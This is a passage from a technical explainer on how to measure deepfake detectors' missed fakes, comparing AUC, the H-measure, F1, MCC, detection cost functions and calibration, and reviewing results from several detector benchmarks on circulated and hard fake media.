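Each threshold is best for a particular balance of costs between the two kinds of error, and that balance depends on the detector's scores, so AUC weights the same costs differently for detectors with different scores. In one of Hand's examples, two classifiers both have an AUC of 0.75. The calculation for one puts a weight of about 0.7 on the possibility that the two errors are equally serious, while the calculation for the other puts no weight on it. But the harm a missed fake does to a bank's customer can't depend on which software the bank bought. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height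 in inches and another's in centimetres, and then comparing the numbers.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, applies the same weights to every classifier. It divides a classifier's average lowest loss by the loss of a classifier that can't tell the groups apart, then subtracts the result from 1, so a useless classifier scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. H and AUC can rank classifiers differently. On a small set of bank customers, Hand found that one classifier had a lower AUC than another (0.567 against 0.591) but a higher H (0.038 against 0.035). The example doesn't show that such reversals are common, since both classifiers were poor and the differences were tiny.

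Someone has to choose the weights for the H-measure. Hand's default, a bell-like curve called the Beta(2,2) distribution, gives the most weight to equal costs. Only 0.03% of the weight goes to cases where a missed fake costs at least 99 times as much as a false alarm. For the bank with a €20 phone call and a €5,000 fraud, the ratio was 249.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) changed the default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* after users reported problems with rare classes. Under the new default, the most likely value of F / (F + M) equals the prevalence, so if there are 1,000 genuine transactions for each fraudulent one, the most likely case is that a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. The curve is still broad, and at 1% prevalence it gives only about 2% of its weight to ratios of 99 or more. Tying costs to prevalence is also only a convention,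 since a phone call costs €20 however common fraud is. Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend that researchers use their own knowledge of the costs instead of the default where they can.

### The reply

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defended AUC, observing that Hand's objection does not apply to it as a measure of ranking. In that sense, AUC is the chance that a random fake scores above a random genuine item. This chance does not depend on how missed fakes are weighted against false alarms, and it means the same thing for every detector.

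They also dispute that Hand's reading is the natural one for classification. He assumes that an operator always picks the best threshold for the costs. In practice, operators may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on one dataset may be a poor one on the next. Flach and colleagues instead imagine someone who picks a random item from the test set and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs. If every balance between the errors is equally likely, with prevalence taken into account, then for a large test set:

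**Expected loss = (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4**

The assumptions behind this formula are the same for every detector, so the incoherence disappears. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because a random threshold is often a bad one.

The eight clips at the start of this section illustrate such an average. Their curve has nine points, one for each way of dividing the ranked clips into flagged and passed. The average of the detection rate and the share of genuine clips passed is 50% at both ends of the curve and 62.5% or 75% at the points in between. The mean across all nine points is 64%, compared with 72% for a perfect ranking of eight clips. Flach and colleagues prove that AUC is a rescaled version of this mean.

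They also argue that the H-measure is a small variation on an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and that Hand's choice of weights is as arbitrary as treating all cost balances equally. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) extended the argument by linking several common measures to different ways of choosing a threshold. They advise choosing the threshold by a method that suits what is known about the costs and the prevalence, and comparing expected losses on that basis.

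The reply shows that AUC can be a coherent average. But nobody would run a detector by choosing thresholds at random without considering the consequences of errors, so coherence does not make the average useful to a bank or a court. Hand's assumption is too optimistic for an operator who leaves the threshold at 0.5 and applies the detector to unfamiliar videos. Under either side's argument, nobody can work out a miss rate from an AUC.

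### Comparing rankings

AUC is useful for comparing how well detectors rank the same items. A researcher can compare two AUCs to see whether a new training method separates fakes from genuine videos better than the old one, without first deciding who will use the detector. The comparison is fair if both detectors score the same test set and both AUCs are calculated per frame or both per video. If one detector's ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere, that detector catches more fakes at every false-alarm rate, so it is better regardless of how harmful missed fakes and false alarms are.

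Ranking is also useful when people review the most suspicious items first. If a platform reviews the highest-scoring share of its uploads, and every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, Hand gives the average share of fakes it catches as prevalence/2 + (1 − prevalence) × AUC. When fakes are rare, this is very close to the AUC, so a detector with an AUC of 0.90 would catch about 90% of them on average.

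But no large platform could review half its uploads. The platform in the previous section needed about 450 people to review roughly 1% of its videos. In the equal-spread model, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 would place only about 30% of the fakes in the 1% of videos it scored as most likely to be fake.

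## Which measures reveal missed fakes?

The miss rate at an operator's own threshold shows what share of fakes the detector would miss in use, which an AUC can't show, but it means little without the false-alarm rate. To rank detectors, researchers usually combine the two rates into one number, and some popular combinations favour detectors or thresholds that miss many fakes.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and MCC

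These four measures need only the counts at one threshold. With "fake" as the positive class, TP (true positives) counts the fakes caught, FN (false negatives) counts the fakes missed, FP (false positives) counts the genuine items flagged as fake, and TN (true negatives) counts the genuine items passed.

**Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all items**

**Balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2**

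**F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)**

**MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))**

F1 combines precision and the detection rate into an average that is low if either of them is low. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the detector's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and about 0 if the detector is guessing.

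Take settings A and B from the discussion of costs. A catches 90% of fakes and flags 1% of genuine items, while B catches 99% and flags 10%. If 1% of 100,000 items are fake, the measures come out like this:

| | Flag nothing | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fakes (of 1,000) | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms (of 99,000) | 0 | 990 | 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.9% | 90.1% |
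| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

Flagging nothing gives the highest accuracy. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving the fakes as much total weight as the genuine items, but it scores A and B equally because a percentage point of missed fakes counts as much as a percentage point of false alarms. F1 and MCC are both clearly higher for A. Yet B does less total harm whenever a missed fake is more than 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. A bank in that position that used F1 or MCC to choose between them would pick A and let through ten times as many fakes as with B.

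F1 and MCC also change with the share of fakes in the test set. If half the items were fake, B would have a slightly higher F1 than A (0.947 against 0.942), and both would have an MCC of 0.89. F1 and MCC scores from test sets with different shares of fakes are therefore not comparable.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 measures by two criteria. The first is whether a model gets its best expected score by giving correct probabilities. The second is whether the measure either ignores the consequences of errors or accounts for them properly. Only F1 fails both.

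### Thirty-six detectors on 100 hard images

*VendorBench-100*, the July 2026 test by Deshmukh and colleagues, covers five commercial services, seven general vision-language models and 24 open-source detectors. It uses 79 fakes and 21 genuine images, so always answering "fake" earns 79% accuracy and an F1 of 0.88, but an MCC of 0. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore rank the detectors by MCC and use AUC only to break ties. One of the tested models, GLM-5.2, flagged every genuine image as fake and still has an F1 of 0.83, but its MCC is −0.15.

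| Detector | AUC | Fakes missed (of 79) | Genuine images flagged (of 21) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthScan (commercial) | 0.923 | 51 | 0 | 0.322 |
| Hive AI (commercial) | 0.900 | 55 | 0 | 0.290 |
| Reality Defender (commercial) | 0.890 | 13 | 2 | 0.646 |
| DRCT (open-source) | 0.866 | 51 | 2 | 0.230 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (vision-language) | 0.791 | 51 | 0 | 0.322 |
| dima806_ai_vs_real (open-source) | 0.655 | 0 | 19 | 0.277 |

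Across all 36 detectors, MCC and AUC have a correlation of about 0.86, so a detector that ranks images well usually also classifies them well. The exceptions matter to buyers. For example, TruthScan and Hive AI have higher AUCs than Reality Defender, but at the common threshold of 0.5 they missed about four times as many fakes. TruthScan's scores separate real images from fakes much better than its verdicts do, so a lower threshold would have caught many more fakes, probably with some false alarms.

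Claude Opus 4.8 and TruthScan made the same number of errors of each kind at the 0.5 threshold, so no measure based on those counts can distinguish them. Claude's lower AUC suggests that it would gain less from a different threshold.

MCC helps identify detectors that give nearly the same answer every time, but it doesn't show which error a detector makes. This is a serious weakness for anyone worried about missed fakes. Hive AI and dima806_ai_vs_real have almost the same MCC, yet one missed 55 fakes and the other none.

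Deshmukh and colleagues ran each detector once and calculated no confidence intervals. Most of their hard images are also small, with 78 of the 100 measuring at most 256 pixels on the longer side. The results are therefore a poor guide to how many fakes any of these products would miss in ordinary use, though they are good evidence that a detector can reliably score fakes higher than real images and still miss many fakes at its default threshold.

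### Equal error rate, fixed false-alarm rates and partial AUC

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. It doesn't depend on the mix of fakes and genuine items, but it describes only one threshold, which few operators would choose. If 1% of 100,000 calls are fake, a detector with an EER of 5% misses 50 fakes at that threshold and flags 4,950 genuine calls. *t-DCF* (2018) calls the EER threshold ill-suited to telephone banking because nearly all callers are genuine. Like the AUC, the EER can also hide differences between detectors. The three model detectors in the previous section all have an AUC of 0.90 and EERs of 17% or 18%, but their miss rates at a 1% false-alarm rate range from 39% to 96%.

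An operator who can tolerate only so many false alarms should look at the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. To calculate it at 1%, a researcher finds the score that 1% of the genuine items exceed, then measures the share of fakes above that score. Papers often label this "TPR@1%FPR". In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) found that their company BitMind's video detector had an AUC of 0.822 but caught only 24% of the fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate.

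The measure needs many genuine items. That test had 429 genuine clips, so the threshold depended on about four of them. The 21 genuine images in *VendorBench-100* are far too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate.

Partial AUC is less sensitive to one or two odd items because it averages the detection rate over a range of low false-alarm rates. For a range from 0 to L:

**Partial AUC = (area under the ROC curve from 0 to L) / L**

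Some software rescales the result so that guessing gives 0.5. An average detection rate of 60% over a range up to 5% would then appear as 0.79, so a reader who didn't know about the rescaling would greatly underestimate how many fakes were missed. The average can also hide a poor detection rate at the lowest end of the range.

Collins and colleagues report these measures beside the AUC. In their main comparison, combining four detectors raised the average AUC from 0.930 to 0.949 and the detection rate at 1% false alarms from 56.7% to 64.8%. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the gain in detection rate as 21.2 points rather than about 8, perhaps because the two calculations average over the datasets differently. By either figure, detection at a low false-alarm rate improved more than the AUC did.

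### Detection cost functions

ASVspoof, the series of competitions in detecting fake speech, gave up the EER as its main measure for stand-alone detectors in its fifth edition. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, explain that an operator has to set the threshold in advance and that the two errors aren't equally important. The organisers now use a detection cost function (DCF). In their terminology a "miss" is a rejected genuine recording and a "false alarm" is an accepted fake, so their formula looks reversed. In the terms used here, with M for the cost of a missed fake and F for the cost of a false alarm, it is:

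**DCF = miss rate + β × false-alarm rate**

**β = (F / M) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence**

This is the expected cost per item, divided by prevalence × M. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *ASVspoof 5*, set F at 1, M at 10 and the prevalence at 5%. They reason that genuine speech is far more common in practice, but that an undetected fake is costly. These values give β = 1.9. Because there are 19 genuine recordings for every fake, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate adds nearly twice as much to the expected cost as a one-point rise in the miss rate, even though each missed fake costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

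A detector that passes everything has a DCF of 1, so anything above 1 is worse than having no detector. Setting A has a DCF of 0.119 and setting B has 0.200. If a missed fake were assigned 100 times the cost of a false alarm, β would be 0.19 and B would be better, with a DCF of 0.029 against A's 0.102. The organisers' costs are debatable, but they are stated openly, and anyone who has the error rates can recalculate the DCF with different costs.

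Medical researchers use a similar measure called net benefit, which *Performance evaluation* recommends reporting. For n items, it is (TP − FP × F/M)/n. A detector that flags nothing has a net benefit of 0, so a negative value means false alarms do more harm than catching fakes prevents.

ASVspoof calculates the detection cost function (DCF) in two ways. The minimum DCF uses the threshold that gives the lowest value, which the organisers find using the correct answers. The actual DCF uses a threshold they fix beforehand from the assumed costs and prevalence. The difference between the two is the amount that a badly placed threshold adds.

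The fixed threshold makes sense only if each score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more likely the recording would be if it were genuine than if it were fake. The threshold is −ln 1.9, or about −0.64, so the detector flags a recording if the evidence favours "fake" by more than 1.9 to 1. This is equivalent to the rule for a single item. At 5% prevalence, the odds of a fake start at 1 to 19, and evidence of 1.9 to 1 raises them to 1 to 10. That is a probability of 1/11, which equals F / (F + M).

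The results from 53 teams show why the distinction matters. Among the teams that could use outside data, a system called T45 had the lowest minimum DCF. But its scores ran from 0 to 1, so they were all above the fixed threshold of −0.64, and an operator using that threshold would have accepted every fake. Replacing each score y with ln(y / (1 − y)) greatly reduced its DCF at that threshold without changing the order of the recordings. T45's developers broke no rule, because the organisers encouraged teams to submit log-likelihood ratios but did not require it, and ranked them by minimum DCF.

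### The worst kind of attack

The international biometric standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023) defines separate error rates for accepted attacks and rejected genuine users, and does not weight them by their consequences. The "attack presentation classification error rate" (APCER) is the share of attacks of one kind that the software accepts as genuine. The "bona fide presentation classification error rate" (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects. For attackers with a given level of skill and resources, the overall APCER is the rate for the most successful kind of attack.

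The standard illustrates the reason with two systems, each tested with ten kinds of attack, 100 times per kind. The first detects every attack of nine kinds but none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second detects 85% of each kind. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get in every time. The first system's worst APCER is 100%, while the second's is 15%.

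Deepfake tests would benefit from the same treatment, because an average over ten generators can hide one whose fakes all go undetected. But the worst result can also be due to chance when only a few fakes from each generator are tested. Suppose a detector has a true miss rate of 10% for each of ten generators, and a researcher tests ten fakes from each. There is a 52% chance that the detector misses at least three of the ten fakes from at least one generator, which would make its miss rate for that generator look like 30% or more.

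ISO/IEC also warns that another laboratory may not be able to reproduce the error rates, because a more skilled tester may find better attacks. The standard covers only presentation attacks, so a good result is no evidence that an identity check would stop an injection attack, which bypasses the camera.

### Can an operator treat the scores as probabilities?

An operator who wants to flag everything with at least a 10% chance of being fake needs scores that match real frequencies. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between an item's score and the truth, which is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine item:

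**Brier score = average of (score − truth)²**

The Brier score is 0 when every score is correct and fully confident, and 0.25 when every item gets a score of 0.5. Confident mistakes raise it most. A missed fake with a score of 0.05 adds 0.90 to the sum of squared errors, but one with a score of 0.45 adds only 0.30. When fakes are rare, a program can have a low Brier score even if it can't tell fakes from real items. If 1% of items are fake, a program that gives every item a score of 0.01 has a Brier score of 0.0099.

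The expected calibration error (ECE) isolates the mismatch between confidence and results. A researcher sorts the verdicts into groups, or bins, by how confident the detector was, then compares that confidence with the share of correct verdicts. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) gives the formula:

**ECE = sum over bins of (share of items in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|**

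Suppose 100 clips score 0.9 and 70 of them are fake, while another 100 score 0.2 and 10 of them are fake. The detector's "fake" verdicts have 90% confidence but are right 70% of the time, and its "genuine" verdicts have 80% confidence but are right 90% of the time. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, and the groups are the same size, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

A detector can have a perfect ECE and no ability to detect fakes. If half the clips are fake and every clip scores 0.5, the ECE should be 0. But that result depends on how the researcher forms the bins. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) warns of a bias that arises when the data file lists items in order of their labels. In this example, if the fakes come first, dividing the tied scores into bins in file order separates the fakes from the genuine clips, and the ECE comes out as 0.5 instead of 0.

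A detector that is well calibrated on one dataset may be poorly calibrated on another. Miyachi and Uys found ECEs between 0.03 and 0.09 on most of their datasets for BitMind's detectors, but 0.48 on a large set that included compressed and shrunken images, even though the AUC there was 0.872. On media that had circulated online, items with scores of about 0.65 were fake about 87% of the time. Miyachi and Uys call this underconfidence benign for content moderation, presumably because low scores mean fewer false alarms. But an operator who set the threshold at 0.8, meaning to flag everything with at least an 80% chance of being fake, would let those items through.

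ASVspoof uses a measure called C_llr, which averages the penalty over fakes and genuine recordings separately, so that their mix doesn't matter. If s is the log-likelihood ratio of a recording:

**C_llr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) over genuine recordings + average of log₂(1 + eˢ) over fakes]**

A detector that gives every recording a score of 0, and so provides no information, has a C_llr of 1. The system T27, whose developers had calibrated its scores, achieved 0.2, while some top-ranked systems came close to 1.

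### Files without a verdict

Some detectors give no verdict on certain files because the software fails or a vision-language model refuses to answer. Deshmukh and colleagues leave these files out of the error rates and separately report coverage, the share of files with a verdict. Nemotron, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, had 94% coverage, and its published rates imply that all six images without a verdict were fakes. It missed 56 of the 73 fakes it judged, or 76.7%. Across all 79 fakes, the miss rate is 78.5% if the user treats the other six as genuine, or 70.9% if a person checks those six and recognises them all as fakes.

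The difference can be much larger. Suppose a detector returns no result for 100 of 1,000 fakes and flags 855 of the other 900. Its reported miss rate is 5%, but a platform that publishes everything the detector doesn't flag will publish 145 fakes, or 14.5%. ISO/IEC's standard defines separate non-response rates for attacks and genuine users, which would reveal this problem where a single coverage figure would not.

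Letting a detector abstain on doubtful files can be useful if someone checks them. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (2026) let a new detector skip 10% of the videos in a set of celebrity face swaps, and its AUC rose from 0.957 to 0.979. A rival detector's AUC rose only from 0.951 to 0.958, so the new one was better at identifying which videos it was likely to get wrong. Both scores rose because the skipped videos were excluded from the calculation, not because either detector got better at judging difficult videos.

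A risk-coverage curve shows the whole trade-off by plotting the error rate against the share of files the detector judges. Fatima, Khan and Behzad (2025), in *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations*, observe that papers on detectors rarely report calibration or the effects of abstaining. The usual curve counts missed fakes and false alarms equally, so an operator worried about missed fakes would need a separate curve for them.

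### How much 100 fakes can show

A measured miss rate is an estimate from a sample. The Wilson interval, a standard method, gives a 95% confidence interval for a detector that misses a share p of n fakes:

**(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)**

| Measured miss rate | Interval with 100 fakes | Interval with 1,000 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 0.4% |
| 5% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 3.8% to 6.5% |
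| 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| 20% | 13.3% to 28.9% | 17.6% to 22.6% |

A detector that misses 10 of 100 fakes in a test may have a true miss rate anywhere from one in 18 to more than one in six. The same calculation applies to false alarms. A detector would need to process about 380 genuine items without a false alarm to rule out a false-alarm rate above 1%, and about 3,800 to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

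In *VendorBench-100*, the interval for the miss rate is 54% to 74% for TruthScan and 10% to 26% for Reality Defender, so the difference is too large to attribute to chance. TruthScan's false-alarm rate is much less certain. It raised no false alarms on 21 genuine images, but with so few images the true rate could be as high as 15%.

These intervals assume the items are independent. A hundred frames from five videos contain much less information than a hundred frames from a hundred videos. Collins and colleagues handle a similar problem by resampling whole families of related datasets to calculate their intervals. No formula can account for kinds of fakes missing from the test.

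If missed fakes are the main concern, an evaluation should report:

- the miss rate and false-alarm rate at a threshold fixed before the test, with the number of items behind each
- the detection rate at one or more low false-alarm rates, such as 1%, if there are enough genuine items to measure it
- the miss rate for each kind of fake, including the worst
- the expected cost, with the assumed costs and prevalence
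- coverage for fakes and genuine items separately, and the miss rate if every fake without a verdict counts as missed
- a plot of scores against the actual share of fakes, on material like the operator's own
- a 95% confidence interval for every rate, calculated in a way that allows for related items

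## How well do detectors find fakes that have circulated?

Most published scores come from fakes that researchers made for a test. Two studies used media that people had come across online, and both included commercial detectors. At their default thresholds, the better commercial detectors missed about 6% to 29% of the fake images. They did worse on video, where one detector missed two-thirds of the fakes even though it was fairly good at scoring fake clips as more suspect than real ones. These results can go out of date as vendors update their detectors and forgers switch to new generators.

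### Suspicious media from 2024

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on media that circulated in 2024. Journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public submitted suspicious links and files to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection site. The researchers added posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection contains 2,036 videos, 1,820 audio recordings and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages. Fakes make up 47% of the videos, 39% of the audio and 61% of the images. The researchers removed images and videos without a realistic face, so the results don't cover fake scenes without people.

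Seven people labelled the items. They traced original sources with reverse image searches, read fact-checks, and looked for signs such as malformed hands or lips out of sync with the sound. If they couldn't decide, they marked the item "unknown" and left it out. When the team leader rechecked about a tenth of the labels, 7% to 9% changed, but at most 2% switched between real and fake.

Audio was harder to label, because a skilled impersonator can sound just like a cloned voice. If no source settled the question, the team called a recording fake only if something about it seemed wrong and at least two commercial detectors rated it more than 80% likely to be fake. A cloned voice that those detectors missed could end up labeled "unknown" and excluded from the test, which makes commercial audio detectors look better than they are.

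People mostly sent the researchers media they couldn't judge themselves, so both the fakes and the genuine items are probably harder than average to classify. But fakes that nobody suspected never entered the collection, and the most convincing fakes that did may be among the unknowns. The miss rates cover only fakes that someone suspected and specialists could later identify, so the rate for all circulating fakes could be higher or lower.

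### Open-source detectors before and after retraining

Chandra and colleagues tested nine open-source detectors that had done well on academic datasets. They then retrained each one on 60% of the new collection and tested it on the other 40%.

| Detector | AUC in original tests | AUC on 2024 media | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN (video) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
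| Styleflow (video) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST (audio) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 (audio) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD (images) | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE (images) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.55 or 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The published AUCs support the audio and image figures but give a fall of only about 41% for video. These percentages understate the loss, because an AUC of 0.50 is no better than guessing. A detector that falls from 1.00 to 0.50 has therefore lost all its ability to rank fakes above genuine items. The nine detectors' average AUC was 0.96 in their original tests and 0.53 on the 2024 media.

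The detectors' default thresholds made their results worse. P3 flagged every recording as fake, and UFD flagged almost every image. NPR missed 71% of the fake images, and GenConViT missed half the fake videos and flagged 31% of the genuine ones.

Retraining helped audio detectors most. After retraining, P3 missed 18% of the fakes and flagged 12% of the genuine recordings, while GenConViT missed 35% of the fakes and flagged 17% of the genuine recordings. The retrained detectors had learned from media that came from the same year as the test items and was collected in the same way, so they would probably do worse on the following year's fakes.

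The image detectors seemed to gain little from retraining. NPR's AUC after retraining is 0.73 in the main results but 0.55 in the supplement, and the lower figure better fits the small average gain described in the text. UFD still classified every image as fake. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) trained a detector by the same basic method as UFD, with better-chosen settings, and reached 81% accuracy on the images, against 63% for UFD. So some of the poor result came from how Chandra and colleagues retrained the detector, not from the method or the images.

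### The best commercial detectors of December 2024

Seven companies, including Hive, Reality Defender and Pindrop, let Chandra and colleagues test 22 commercial detectors on data the companies had not seen. The companies' contracts kept the names of the best performers secret. The false-alarm rates here are estimates based on the published precision, the detection rate and the numbers of real and fake items.

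| Commercial detector | AUC | Precision | Fakes missed | Genuine items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for video | 0.79 | 77% | 23% | about 21% |
| Best for audio | 0.93 | 89% | 16% | about 7% |
| Images, highest AUC | 0.90 | 99% | 29% | about 1% |
| Images, highest accuracy | 0.88 | 97% | 21% | about 4% |

The image detector with the highest AUC missed 29% of the fakes. When it flagged an image as fake, it was right 99% of the time, but this precision depends on a collection in which most images are fake. If 1% of images were fake, the same error rates would give a precision of roughly 40%.

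The other image detector had a slightly lower AUC but caught about 100 more of the 1,208 fakes and raised about 20 more false alarms. On this collection, it would be the better choice even if the two errors were equally harmful. If only 1% of images were fake, it would catch 80 more fakes per 100,000 images but raise roughly 2,700 more false alarms, so it would be the better choice only if a missed fake did more than about 30 times as much harm as a false alarm.

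No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues estimate is the minimum for human forensic analysts. They based this estimate on how often the labellers agreed, but labellers can agree on a wrong answer. The labellers could also look up the original source, while the detectors had only the file.

Miyachi and Uys later ran their company BitMind's detectors on the same collection. The April 2026 version had an AUC of 0.915 on the images. On 814 videos, its AUC was 0.822, slightly above the 0.79 of the best commercial detector in 2024. But at its default threshold it missed 161 of 385 fake videos (42%), while the older detector missed 23%. It also raised fewer false alarms (14% against about 21%), so part of the difference in missed fakes comes from where each company set its threshold. BitMind's developers had one advantage in this comparison, because they had about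 16 more months of fakes to learn from.

### Political fakes in September 2025

Lin and colleagues at Purdue University tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database. The database collects political media shared on social platforms, including both fakes and genuine items that people had called fake. The items date from 2018 to September 2025 and mostly concern American politics. Ten hired labellers judged each item without looking anything up. Specialists in political deepfakes then reviewed the doubtful items, including any that at least one labeller had called real, using fact-checks and their knowledge of events.

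Lin and colleagues counted Photoshopped pictures, memes, cartoons and cheapfakes as fake, as well as AI-made media. A detector that correctly found no AI in a Photoshopped picture therefore scored a miss. This was a particular problem for the general vision-language models in the test, because the prompt asked how likely an item was to be "AI-generated". The researchers don't give separate results for deepfakes, so the miss rates for deepfakes alone may be lower.

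The twelve academic detectors had AUCs of at most 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos. Three detectors from a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, reached at most 0.57 on images and 0.66 on videos. One of these three caught only one of the 173 fake images it scored and none of the fake videos. Its developers had designed it for an older family of image generators, so the result is better evidence that the detector was out of date than that it was poorly made.

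Among the academic detectors, F3Net had the highest accuracy on images, 89%, and missed only 5 of 173 fakes. But those figures imply that it also labeled all 15 genuine images it scored as fake, so choosing it for its low miss rate would have been no better than treating every image as fake.

Commercial tools and paid general models did much better on images. Lin and colleagues tested the commercial tools in September 2025, at a threshold of 0.5 unless a tool gave its own verdict. These are some of the results, with the rates converted to the nearest whole numbers:

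| Detector | Image AUC | Fake images missed (of 200) | Genuine images flagged (of 32) | Video AUC | Fake videos missed (of 141) | Genuine videos flagged (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 0.96 | 11 | 4 | not tested | | |
| AI or Not | 0.95 | 24 | 1 | 0.59 | 24 | 19 |
| Hive | 0.94 | 37 | 1 | 0.78 | 93 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 36 | 0 | 0.85 | 52 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 | 28 | 1 | 0.80 | 39 | 6 |
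| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 13 | 13 | 0.80 | 35 | 10 |

GPT-5 had the highest image AUC but missed 18% of the fakes. Hive missed 18.5%, somewhat less than the 22% another detector missed in posts from Canada's 2025 election. Reality Defender missed only 5.5%, with an AUC slightly below GPT-5's. However, the test had only 32 genuine images, so Reality Defender's false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 5% to 28%. Reality Defender also missed far fewer fakes than Hive in the July 2026 test by Deshmukh and colleagues, though both did worse on those deliberately hard images.

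Four other commercial tools, Winston, BrandWell, Illuminarty and Deepfake Detector, missed between 32% and 59% of the fake images, and all were less than 65% accurate. Lin and colleagues note that several vendors advertise accuracy above 98%. A program that labeled everything fake would have been 86% accurate on the images and 82% accurate on the videos. Four of the nine commercial image tools were more accurate than that, but none of the three video tools were.

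Paid general models have an advantage on famous fakes that they may not have on new ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that some can look up current information online. News organisations have written about many political fakes from 2023 and 2024, so a model could recognise one from the coverage without finding any flaw in the picture.

The commercial tools received the whole video file, but Lin and colleagues showed the general models only ten frames from each video. They averaged only the scores above 0.5, if there were any, so one suspicious frame was enough to make the whole video count as fake. If a model wrongly flagged 10% of genuine frames, and these errors were independent, it would flag 65% of genuine videos. Frames from the same video resemble each other, so the actual effect is smaller, but the rule still makes missed fakes rarer and false alarms more common. Even with this rule,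 GPT-5 missed 37% of the fake videos.

### Which error was Hive making?

Lin and colleagues call the miss rate the "false acceptance rate". They use the term consistently in their tables, but in the text they describe Hive's rate of 65.96% on videos as "a strong tendency to misclassify real videos as fake", when it measures how often Hive misclassified fake videos as real.

The tables are right, because missing 93 of 141 fakes gives 65.96%, and no whole number out of 32 genuine videos does. The description of the dataset gives 146 fake and 27 genuine videos, but the published rates don't fit those totals. Hive's accuracy of 44.51% means that it judged 77 of the 173 videos correctly. It caught 48 fakes, so the other 29 correct verdicts were on genuine videos, and it wrongly flagged only 3 of the 32. An operator who believed the text might raise Hive's threshold to prevent false alarms, and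 Hive would then miss even more than the 93 fakes it already missed.

The same confusion makes another tool look better than it was. Incode, which specialises in identity checks and rejects images without a large enough face, missed only 2.56% of the fake images it accepted. Lin and colleagues credit it with minimising "false positives". But its AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. A flagged fake always scores higher than a genuine image that passes, so the AUC can't be lower than the detection rate multiplied by the share of genuine images passed:

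**AUC ≥ detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)**

Incode detected 97.4% of the fakes, but given its AUC of 0.527, it must also have flagged at least 46% of the genuine images. It missed few fakes largely because it flagged so many images overall.

### Free tools in a blinded test

In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) tested six free tools that are available to people without access to a commercial service. Three give a verdict, and the other three highlight traces, such as uneven compression or repeated patches, that the user has to interpret. Two investigators with police experience ran the tests without knowing which images were fake. The study did not test circulated fakes, because its images came from research datasets and known generators.

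| Free tool | What it gives the user | Fakes missed | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceOnLive | Verdict | 30% | 8% |
| Bitmind | Verdict | 48% | 8% |
| DecopyAI | Verdict | 52% | 7% |
| Forensically | Traces to interpret | 17% | 30% |
| FotoForensics | Traces to interpret | 16% | 43% |
| InVID & WeVerify | Traces to interpret | 13% | 62% |

The first three tools were tested on 150 images and the others on a different set of 100, so only rates within each group are directly comparable. Some genuine photographs in the second set had ordinary edits, which also leave traces. InVID & WeVerify also made an unedited photograph look suspicious because a brightly coloured object stood out against its background.

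All three tools that give a verdict missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars. Ten images is a small sample, but a tool that misses all of them probably has a true miss rate above 70% for that kind of image. Their results varied widely on other generators. DecopyAI caught all ten faces from StyleGAN3 but only one of ten from StarGAN2, while Bitmind caught four of ten from each.

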